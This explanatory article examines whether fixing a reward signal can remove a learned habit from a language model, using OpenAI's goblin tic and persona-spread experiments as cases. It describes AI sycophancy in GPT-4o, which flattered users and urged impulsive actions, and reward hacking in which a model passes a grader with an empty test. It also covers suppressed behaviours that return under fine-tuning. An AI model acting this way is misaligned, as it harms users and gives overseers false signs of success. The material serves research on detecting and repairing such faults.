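# Whether correcting the reward can remove a learned behaviour from a language model without full retraining

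## What is a reward-model fix, and what would count as removing a behaviour?

Developers turn a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text, into a chat assistant partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Sometimes the scoring favours something nobody wanted, such as flattery or a pet phrase, and the model acquires the habit. A reward fix changes the scoring so that later training stops favouring the habit. If the scores come from a separate trained model, called a reward model, the change is a reward-model fix.

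A reward-model fix corrects the scoring, but the learned behaviour is in the language model. Whether the fix removes that behaviour depends on how training works and on what counts as removal.

### How a chat model acquires its habits

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about senators, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answered with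 two sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

The difference between these two models comes from post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is trained to imitate good answers to prompts, using the same next-token prediction as before. The answers come from people or, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from existing models.

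The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the answers itself. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A rollout is an output that the policy generates during training to be scored. The score is the reward signal. It can come from a rule that checks whether a sum is right, a grader that marks the answer (often another language model with written instructions), or a reward model that has learned from many comparisons in which people or AI systems picked the better of two answers. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour at the end of training.

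Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, can reinforce a behaviour that nobody meant to reward. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Suppose four answers to a physics question are equally correct, but one contains a joke and the reward model happens to score jokes slightly higher. The answer with the joke then scores above the average. Because GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same credit, the update makes both the physics and the joke more likely. If this happens over thousands of prompts, the model learns to tell jokes.

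Modern post-training has many rounds, and developers often use the outputs of one round as training data for the next. Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which the developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, keeps the best and fine-tunes the model on those. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this at scale for its reasoning model R1. It took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from near the end of a reinforcement learning run, used it to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on them and then ran more reinforcement learning. Developers also collect preference comparisons on answers from their own recent models, and use the outputs of a strong model to train a weaker one.

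A habit that began as a quirk of the scoring can end up in the text of a dataset, and the next model then learns it by imitation. Correcting the reward does not change that text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this loop in models that kept mentioning goblins.

### Why editing the reward changes nothing in a finished model

A trained model consists of its parameters, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token. During reinforcement learning, the reward signal determines how those numbers change, and they stay fixed once training stops. The model's answer to a user then depends on the parameters and the prompt, and normally no reward is computed. Deleting the faulty reward model would therefore not change the assistant's behaviour.

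Services that use best-of-N sampling are a partial exception. They generate several answers to each question and use a reward model to choose which to show, so correcting the reward model would immediately change what their users see. But Lambert states that best-of-N sampling does not modify the underlying model, and the habit would still appear in the answers the service discards.

A reward fix therefore acts only through later training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy only on the prompts the developer includes, using the answers the policy produces. Removing a bonus is also weaker than imposing a penalty. An answer that scores exactly at its group's average produces no update, so a corrected reward that neither rewards nor penalises jokes does not directly discourage them.

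### The available repairs, from cheap to expensive

The quickest repair is an instruction in the system prompt, the developer's text that chat services place before the user's conversation. A line there can tell the model to avoid the behaviour. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the assistant markedly sycophantic (eager to please and agree). The company completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong, and edited the system prompt late that night. Such an edit does not change the model's parameters, so any effect lasts only as long as the instruction is in place.

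Continued training with a corrected reward takes more computation because the developer must generate and score new rollouts, but it starts from the finished model and keeps what that model has learned. The developer can combine it with a data filter that removes examples of the habit from the datasets used in later training. The filter is little more than a text search if the habit is a word, but if it is an attitude, someone has to decide which answers show it. Neither the corrected reward nor the filter changes the model until the developer trains with it.

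The developer may also return to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI began doing this on the Monday, and restoring the previous GPT-4o took about 24 hours, most of which went on keeping the service stable. A rollback can take less compute than any further training, but it discards every improvement made since the checkpoint and only helps if the behaviour started after it. It therefore works well for a fault introduced by one recent update, but if the fault built up over several generations of models, there may be no clean version to restore.

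A more extensive fix is to repeat some or all of the training. The developer can keep the base model and redo post-training with corrected rewards and cleaned data, or start from nothing and redo pretraining too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the difference in compute between these options for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The figures below are for the final training runs of the version with 32 billion parameters. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the specialised processors used for this training.

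| Stage (Olmo 3, 32B) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 |
| Mid-training on curated data, and extension to long texts | 52,555 |
| SFT on reasoning examples, shared by both variants | 18,070 |
| Remaining post-training, reasoning variant | 96,561 |
| Remaining post-training, instruction-following variant | 7,128 |

Redoing all of the reasoning variant's post-training would thus take about a tenth of the computation used to train the base model. For the instruction-following variant, it would take a little over 2 per cent. The gap is smaller in calendar time because post-training involves many short runs and repeated checks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, gives about 47 days for pretraining with its extensions and about 9 days for post-training.

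These ratios somewhat understate the computation a repair would need. Morrison and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the project's GPU-hours went into experiments, failed runs and comparisons. The share was above 90 per cent for reinforcement learning, where the team had to iterate on the design of the reward, among other things. A developer who repeats post-training can reuse the old recipe, but the corrected reward is new and may need several attempts. The ratios also vary between developers and are changing. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5 per cent as much computation as pretraining the base model, and he expects spending on post-training to keep growing.

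All the repairs here except repeated pretraining keep the base model, so they count as "without retraining the whole model". Repeated post-training is the borderline case, because it discards the model that learned the behaviour and trains a new one from the same base model. It should be the most thorough of the permitted repairs, unless the pretraining or mid-training data already contained outputs showing the behaviour, in which case the new model would start with some of it.

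### Removed, suppressed, or confined to certain contexts

If a habit no longer shows up in tests after one of these repairs, the developer still needs something to compare the model with to tell whether the habit is gone. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make trained models lose particular data or abilities, provides a comparison. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two aims. Untraining aims for a model indistinguishable from one trained on everything except a given set of examples. Unlearning a behaviour is more demanding, because the result should match a model trained without any of the examples that carry the behaviour, including those the developer never listed, and in practice no one can list them all.

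For a habit that came from a reward, the natural comparison is a model trained in the same way but with the correct reward from the start. Most developers will not have this model, since training it is the expense they hoped to avoid, but the comparison still defines what it means to remove the habit. To illustrate the three outcomes, imagine an assistant that has learned to open its answers with "What a great question!"

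The behaviour is **removed** if it is no more frequent, and no easier to induce, than in the comparable model that never learned it. The phrase may still appear occasionally, since people write it and any model will sometimes produce it. But if a shop later fine-tunes the assistant on its own customer emails, the compliment should return no faster than it would appear in the other model after the same fine-tuning.

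The behaviour is **suppressed** if it is rare in tests but returns easily, with a cue or a little further training. For example, the assistant passes every check, but after the shop fine-tunes it on a few dozen cheerful emails, every answer soon opens with the compliment again. The same fine-tuning would have made the comparable model's tone only slightly warmer.

A **conditional** behaviour appears only when the prompt contains particular cues, often ones that resemble the original training data. For example, the assistant answers questions about trains and recipes plainly, but gives the compliment every time a student pastes in an essay, because training first rewarded it in essay feedback. The right prompt can bring the behaviour out without further training. The categories can overlap, since a behaviour that survives in one context may also be easy to revive in others.

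He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, make these distinctions testable. They use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can try remedies on it. One has a narrow trigger. It answers multiple-choice questions normally until the prompt contains a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher has endorsed option E, and then it follows the hint to the wrong answer. Another has a broad trigger and gives harmful answers to many kinds of open-ended questions. After a repair, they check how far the behaviour has dropped, whether the model is still good at its ordinary work, and whether the behaviour returns (reactivation) under further training, either on examples of the bad behaviour or on unrelated reasoning problems.

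*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, treats suppression as a legitimate and more practical aim than true removal, because removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model. This seems right for a verbal tic. If the compliment returns after an update, users are mildly annoyed and the developer adds a line to the system prompt.

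The same relapse is much more serious when the behaviour is harmful. The sycophantic GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI linked to risks for mental health and emotional over-reliance. Its sycophancy was also harder to spot than a repeated phrase. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good before launch, and none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Rarity is also less reassuring when the behaviour is harmful. Most spot checks would miss a harmful answer that appears once in ten thousand replies, but a service that gives a million replies a day would produce a hundred of them.

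Some people will also deliberately try to restore a harmful behaviour, whereas few would try to restore a tic. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey written with attackers in mind, suppression works only against people who can do no more than send a model ordinary prompts. Adversarial prompts or unusual sampling methods may recover what was suppressed. Against someone who has the model's parameters, the survey counts only true forgetting as a defence, and it describes that as an open problem for large models. Developers who release a model's parameters give everyone that access, and many people who download such models fine-tune them for their own purposes.

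## What happened with OpenAI's goblins?

From late 2025, several of OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers, mostly in figures of speech. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including a "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins". OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April 2026. It traced the habit to one reward and listed what it had done in response.

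### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its answers for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be added to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and its post links to an older Reddit thread on that point.

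These are relative changes. The text of the post does not give the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, so the starting level could have been very low.

Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which added a set of instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for Nerdy asked for a playful, wise and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who would undercut pretension with playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7 per cent of all goblin mentions.

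A playful prompt alone could explain some of that. But goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher, and did so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

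That percentage is a share of datasets and does not measure the size of the bonus. OpenAI gives neither that size nor the number of datasets, but there must have been at least 21, because no smaller number can produce 76.2 per cent (16 out of 21 does). If the reward had no bias for or against creatures, so that each of 21 independent datasets was equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more would lean in favour a little over 1 per cent of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be rarer still. OpenAI picked this signal out of several, which weakens the calculation somewhat, but chance is still a poor explanation.

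It is less clear which feature of the answers the reward favoured. Even among answers to the same task, one that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblin. Changing only the creature word in each answer and scoring it again would separate the two, but OpenAI reports no such test. The difference may not matter much for the model's habits, because training would reinforce the goblin along with the rest of the answer, like the joke in the physics example.

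OpenAI writes "reward signal" throughout its post and doesn't specify whether the signal came from a trained reward model or a grader. Mother Jones attributed the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not say this. The goblin case is therefore an example of correcting a reward, but not necessarily a reward model.

### How the goblins spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out whether the habit was transferring, the company tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

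Goblins could have risen by nearly the same relative amount elsewhere while most of them still appeared in Nerdy answers. Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 2 per cent to 10 per cent under Nerdy, and from 0.02 per cent to 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Both rises are fivefold, but goblins would still be a hundred times rarer elsewhere than under Nerdy.

OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The two curves rose together, as we would expect from transfer in a model that uses the same parameters for every prompt. But other rewards and data were also shaping the model at the time, and OpenAI does not report a control run without the Nerdy reward. Researchers have since set up cleaner versions of the experiment. For example, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) builds its training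 data from goblin-filled answers written under a Nerdy-style prompt.

The company also describes a second route, through the reuse of model outputs as training data. It sets this out as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in later rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
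5. The model becomes still more inclined to produce the word.

From the fourth step on, the habit can continue without a reward. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found the tic words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The search found examples in the training data that could have fed the loop. It is unknown how much they contributed, because measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without them.

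### Where the figure of 3,881 per cent comes from

Some news outlets highlighted a much larger rise of 3,881 per cent. That figure comes from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each personality. The figures below come from PC Gamer's report on the chart.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | New level as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
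| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient | fell | below 1 |
| Professional | fell | below 1 |

The 3,881 per cent is thus the rise within Nerdy alone. We can roughly estimate the rise across ChatGPT by assuming that the default personality represents everything outside Nerdy, that Nerdy had the same share of responses under both models, and that the 66.7 per cent share applies to GPT-5.4. On these assumptions, mentions per response across ChatGPT rose to about four and a half times their earlier level, and Nerdy accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase.

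The chart is also hard to reconcile with the near-equal rise that OpenAI saw during training. Between the two released models, goblins became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under the default personality. This may be because the training measurement follows samples during training, while the chart compares two finished products that can differ in many other ways, and each personality has its own prompt. The Professional prompt, for instance, may leave little room for goblins. Other parts of training may also have reduced the habit in ordinary answers. OpenAI does not explain the difference. According to the chart, the habit spread most strongly to the personalities whose names suggest a manner close to Nerdy's, but by GPT-5.4 it was still weak in the answers most people would have seen.

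### The four repairs

OpenAI made four changes:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4.
- It removed the reward signal that favoured goblins.
- It filtered training data that contained creature words.
- It added an instruction against creatures to the prompt that GPT-5.5 receives in Codex.

The first and last of these change only the prompt, and the other two take effect only through later training. The post describes no further training of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 to remove the habit, so none of the four would have removed it from a model that already had it.

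Goblin mentions nevertheless fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before it answers, and Nerdy's share of traffic explains how. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but about two-thirds of goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining third, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

If Nerdy is retired and its users then get goblins at the same rate as everyone else, the million responses will contain about 103 mentions instead of 300, a fall of roughly two-thirds, with no change to the model's parameters. OpenAI attributes the actual drop to the retirement and does not present it as a change in the model, but someone who saw only the falling curve could easily mistake it for a successful repair. To find out whether the model has changed, a developer has to compare responses to the same prompt, for example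 by giving the model the old Nerdy prompt again and counting the mentions.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

GPT-5.5, released in late April 2026, never had a Nerdy personality for users to select, but OpenAI still recorded another increase in mentions of goblins and gremlins over GPT-5.4. The Nerdy prompt could not have caused this increase, so the habit must have been in the model's ordinary behaviour.

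The size of this increase depends on the baseline, which OpenAI's caption leaves unclear. If the baseline is GPT-5.4 after the retirement, the increase could be small. If it is the earlier level, which included Nerdy's contribution, then goblins must have become nearly three times as common in ordinary answers, because by the arithmetic above those answers had supplied only a third of the total.

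People outside the company noticed the increase too. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), apparently a repost of a press report, reports that the evaluation site Arena found more goblins, gremlins and trolls in GPT-5.5's answers, especially when the model was not in its high-thinking mode. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked much more like a goblin. One drawing is weak evidence, but a filter that searches for creature words would not have caught it.

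OpenAI says the goblins appeared in GPT-5.5 because the model began training before the company had found their cause. Employees noticed them as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the instruction.

OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool, so the public learned of the instruction before the company explained it. Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI's explanation. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Ars Technica, as quoted by Slashdot, found the ban twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, but not in the prompts for earlier models in the same file.

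OpenAI also published a command for users who want the model to keep mentioning the creatures. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. The command would serve no purpose if the model had lost the habit, so OpenAI's account describes a behaviour that the prompt suppresses in GPT-5.5 in Codex and that returns when the prompt is removed. The company gives no counts of creature mentions with and without the line.

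### Was the fix superficial?

eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes Andy Berman, chief executive of the software company Runlayer, who summed up the fix as a system prompt telling the model never to talk about goblins. The headline of TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) implies that OpenAI had tried to repair the model and failed.

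Berman's description is accurate for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it leaves out the reward removal and the data filter, the parts of the repair aimed at the cause. The TidBITS headline treats GPT-5.5 as a test of those parts, but the model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so it cannot show what happens when a model trains without it. The creature words in its fine-tuning data are further evidence that GPT-5.5 was not such a test. Some of the changes could conceivably have reached the later stages of its training, since OpenAI does not date them exactly. Techflie quotes an OpenAI engineer replying to a user's gremlin example with "I thought we fixed this sorry", which could refer to the training or just to the instruction.

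This answer is a reason not to conclude that the repair failed, but it is not evidence that the repair worked. If GPT-5.5 was not a test of the corrected reward and the filtered data, that evidence has to come from a later model.

Other commenters doubted that training was the cause. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an hour's experiments on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten samples per prompt. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. The most goblin-prone model in these tests was GPT-5.2, which gave "goblin" eight times out of ten when asked for its favourite word beginning with g and ending with n. The author thought an artefact of reinforcement learning should have shown up in such simple prompts, and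 so took the results as evidence against that explanation. The author leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

The experiments are too small, and too unlike the cases users complained about, to support that conclusion. If a model mentioned goblins in a quarter of its answers, ten samples in a row would still contain none about 6 per cent of the time, and the real rate was surely much lower than a quarter. The prompts also mostly asked for a single word, whereas users had seen goblins used as metaphors in longer answers. The author ran every test at high reasoning effort, where Arena found the increase less noticeable. The suggestion about personas is close to OpenAI's finding that the habit was strongest under one persona. The experiments do show how easily a quick check can miss a habit that depends on context.

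Other objections concern the origin of the word. Readers of the LessWrong post pointed out that programmers have long written about gnomes and gremlins inside machines, for example in an early Unix manual, and that someone on X had called GPT-5 a "research goblin". In another discussion, a commenter wondered whether the goblins came from an influential blog's use of that nickname, but withdrew the idea after learning that users had reported goblins in April 2025, months before the blog post.

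These sources may well explain why a model would use goblins as a playful image, but they do not explain why 2.5 per cent of the responses contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI argues that a general trend on the internet would have spread more evenly. The two accounts are compatible, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes produces. The model must therefore have mentioned goblins occasionally before the Nerdy reward could make them more frequent. Removing the reward would stop that increase but leave the word in the model's vocabulary.

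### What is known about later models

GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models came out months after OpenAI found the cause, so they are the obvious models to check for the repair's effect. As of early October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a goblin rate for any of them.

An updated GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August. The release's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists evaluations of disallowed content, jailbreaks, health answers, factual errors and dangerous capabilities, but none of verbal tics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, which announced two of the cheaper GPT-6 models in September, has a section on collaboration style, and a companion note on how those models communicate covers stock terminology and awkward phrasing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the note gives selected side-by-side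 examples but no general rate for any tic. The review covers eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and finds that comparable measurements are sparse for all the newest models.

There also seems to be no published account of whether the Codex prompts for these models still contain the ban on creatures. Without one, even a clear drop in complaints would be hard to interpret, because users would see few goblins whether the corrected training had worked or OpenAI had kept the ban in each new prompt.

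## Why does a behaviour rewarded in one setting appear in others?

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without that prompt. The same parameters process every prompt, so an update that makes the model more likely to mention goblins after one prompt can have the same effect after any other.

That explains why a behaviour can spread, but not how far. Some behaviours appear only with the prompt used in training, while others appear almost everywhere. The difference matters because a repair has to work in every setting where the behaviour now occurs.

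### The role of the default persona

A chat model given no special instructions behaves like a generic helpful assistant, which researchers call its default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) linked this persona to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that the default persona still influences the model when a prompt asks for a different character, such as a detective or a nerdy mentor. If the model treats the training prompt much like the default, training changes the shared persona and the behaviour spreads to other settings. If the prompt evokes a very different character, training mostly changes that character.

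A small experiment motivated the idea. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to accept harmful requests without a system prompt. Its acceptance rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. When they then added a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2 per cent of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. The instruction reduced the new default behaviour but did not eliminate it, which is a reason to expect that some of a learned behaviour will remain after any repair that only adds a line to the prompt.

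For the main test, the researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins
- keeping mathematical reasoning short
- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- reward hacking, in which the model writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem

In one study, researchers trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", angel and cyborg personas, and a string of random characters. The training examples for each behaviour were the same under every prompt, so any difference in how far it spread had to come from the prompt.

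The researchers measured spread with a quantity they call narrowness:

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(o; s) over the other prompts o

Here B(o; s) is how often the behaviour appears under prompt o in a model trained under prompt s. The average excludes prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. Suppose a model trained under a detective prompt mentions goblins in 60 per cent of its answers under that prompt, and in 5, 10 and 15 per cent under three others. The average under the other three is 10 per cent, so narrowness is 50 percentage points, and the behaviour is mostly confined to the detective prompt. If the other rates were 50, 55 and 60 per cent, narrowness would be only 5 points. A low value indicates spread only if the model learned the behaviour, because a model that never mentions goblins also scores zero.

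They also measured how close each system prompt was to the default persona. Before any fine-tuning, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model after each prompt, averaged the activations at the last token, and compared that average with the one for the default prompt. Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower habits. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second. The strength of the relationship differed between behaviours, so the researchers use distance to rank prompts and do not claim that it predicts how far a particular habit will spread.

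Activation patching gave some evidence about the mechanism. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activations at one layer, for a chosen part of the input, with those of the model before fine-tuning. If the behaviour became rarer, that part of the input had been helping to produce it. They compared the system prompt with the short marker that opens the assistant's turn. Where the goblin habit had stayed narrow, patching the system prompt reduced it substantially and patching the marker did little. The pattern was the opposite in the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", where the habit had spread widely. The marker is identical in every conversation, so a habit that depends on it can appear under other personas. Reward hacking showed the same general relationship. For example, in a model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the marker at a single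 layer lowered reward hacking from 72 to 46 per cent.

### Earlier training makes later habits spread further

Developers train models in many stages, so the researchers also tested whether an earlier stage affects a later one. They first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it the habit again under a particular persona. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three personas.

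| Training | Under the second-stage persona | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only (no system prompt) | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only (one persona) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, the second stage, which trained the model under one persona, left a gap of 63.5 points between how often goblins appeared under that persona and how often they appeared under other prompts. Running the first stage beforehand cut the gap to 4.8 points. Much of that drop came from the first stage alone, which had already put goblins into 46.4 per cent of answers under other prompts. But the second stage then raised that rate by more than 20 points, whereas on its own it had added almost nothing. Training under one persona therefore spread the habit much more widely in a model that already had it.

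The effect also carried over from one behaviour to another. When the researchers trained the goblin behaviour first and sycophancy second, the sycophancy's narrowness fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. After the goblin stage, the other personas had also moved closer to the default, as the theory predicts.

To test the role of distance more directly, they trained the model under one persona to answer ordinary web text as it would by default, before teaching it a behaviour. This made the behaviour spread further in all nine combinations they tried. For the persona that used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, distance from the default fell by about 94 per cent, and the narrowness of reward hacking learned under it fell from 18.5 points to roughly zero. The narrowness of the goblin behaviour fell much less, from 61.9 to 51.3, so something other than distance must have kept it tied to that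 prompt.

The narrowness figure of 61.9 comes from the closest laboratory match to OpenAI's case, and it means that very few of the goblins appeared in responses to other prompts. This need not conflict with the nearly equal relative rise that OpenAI saw, because narrowness is a difference in percentage points, and a rise from almost nothing to 0.4 per cent barely changes it.

These experiments differ from OpenAI's situation. The models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, and the researchers trained small add-on sets of parameters rather than the whole network. They taught the goblin habit by imitation, so the results do not show how the effect of a small bonus in reinforcement learning would spread. They also defined a context as a fixed system prompt, but *The Assistant Axis* found that certain kinds of ordinary conversation can draw a model away from its default persona. Whether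 habits learned in such conversations follow the same pattern is an open question.

### Holding the default persona in place

If habits spread by changing the default persona, a developer could try to stop that persona from changing. The researchers call their method persona-preserving regularisation. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = task loss + D(original model ‖ new model), both under the default prompt

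D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the new model gives every continuation the same probability as the original, and it increases as their probabilities diverge. Training therefore penalises changes to the model's default behaviour, but not changes to its behaviour under the training prompt.

When the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B the goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" without the penalty, the habit appeared in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under others. With the penalty, the figures were 64.0 and 6.1 per cent. The penalty left the habit about as strong under the training prompt but mostly confined it there. That is useful if a developer wants one persona to be playful without changing the others. If the habit is harmful and the developer does not know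 about it, the penalty could make things worse, because tests under ordinary prompts would be less likely to reveal it.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader that gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. The model could therefore pass with a wrong program by including a test that checked nothing. They measured how often the model did this under four system prompts, one of which told it not to.

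| Method | Correct solutions, training prompt | Correct solutions, no system prompt | Reward hacking across the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.4% | 43.3% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO with a standard KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0–0.2% |

After ordinary GRPO, the model exploited the loophole in 53.6 per cent of its answers even when the prompt forbade it. Persona-preserving regularisation almost eliminated the behaviour, even under the training prompt, where its penalty did not apply. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only if the model tries it, and that keeping the default persona makes the model less likely to do so. In imitation learning, by contrast, the training examples supply the behaviour even if the model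 was unlikely to produce it itself.

The standard KL penalty, which applies under the training prompt itself, also reduced reward hacking to zero, so the new method's advantage is that it kept more of the accuracy gained in training. This advantage is less certain than the fall in reward hacking, because the differences are a few percentage points and the spread between runs was up to about 6 points.

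The method is limited as a repair because it preserves the default behaviour of whichever model training starts from. If that model already mentions goblins by default, the method would help to preserve that behaviour. The developer would need an earlier model without the behaviour to use as the reference, and if one exists, rolling back to it may also be an option.

### How a reward on one prompt changes answers to another

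Persona distance helps to predict how far a behaviour will spread, but reinforcement learning scores answers to many prompts at once, and the resulting updates can reinforce or oppose one another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a model with only 101,706 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer at every step. The model multiplies single digits, with 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, an automatic checker accepts the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Li and colleagues kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

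An accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, so the average score is V, the share of answers that pass. Training makes a wrong answer more likely on problems where the checker accepts it, because it scores 1 − V above average, and less likely on problems where the checker rejects it, because it scores V below average. All the problems use the same parameters, so training on one also affects the model's answers to the others. The size of this effect depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer to the problem being trained on, and on how closely the parameters connect the two problems.

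If those two factors are the same everywhere and the checker accepts the wrong answer on a share u of the problems, the overall push is proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Suppose 60 per cent of answers pass, so V is 0.6. A wrong answer accepted on 80 per cent of problems gets a push of +0.2 and becomes more common across all problems. One accepted on 30 per cent gets a push of −0.3 and becomes rarer, even though it still earns full marks on some problems. As V rises during training, a wrong answer that was becoming more common may later become rarer. The formula covers only one of the ways problems affect each other, and Li and colleagues found that the others are about as large, so it is only a guide to whether an answer will become more or less common.

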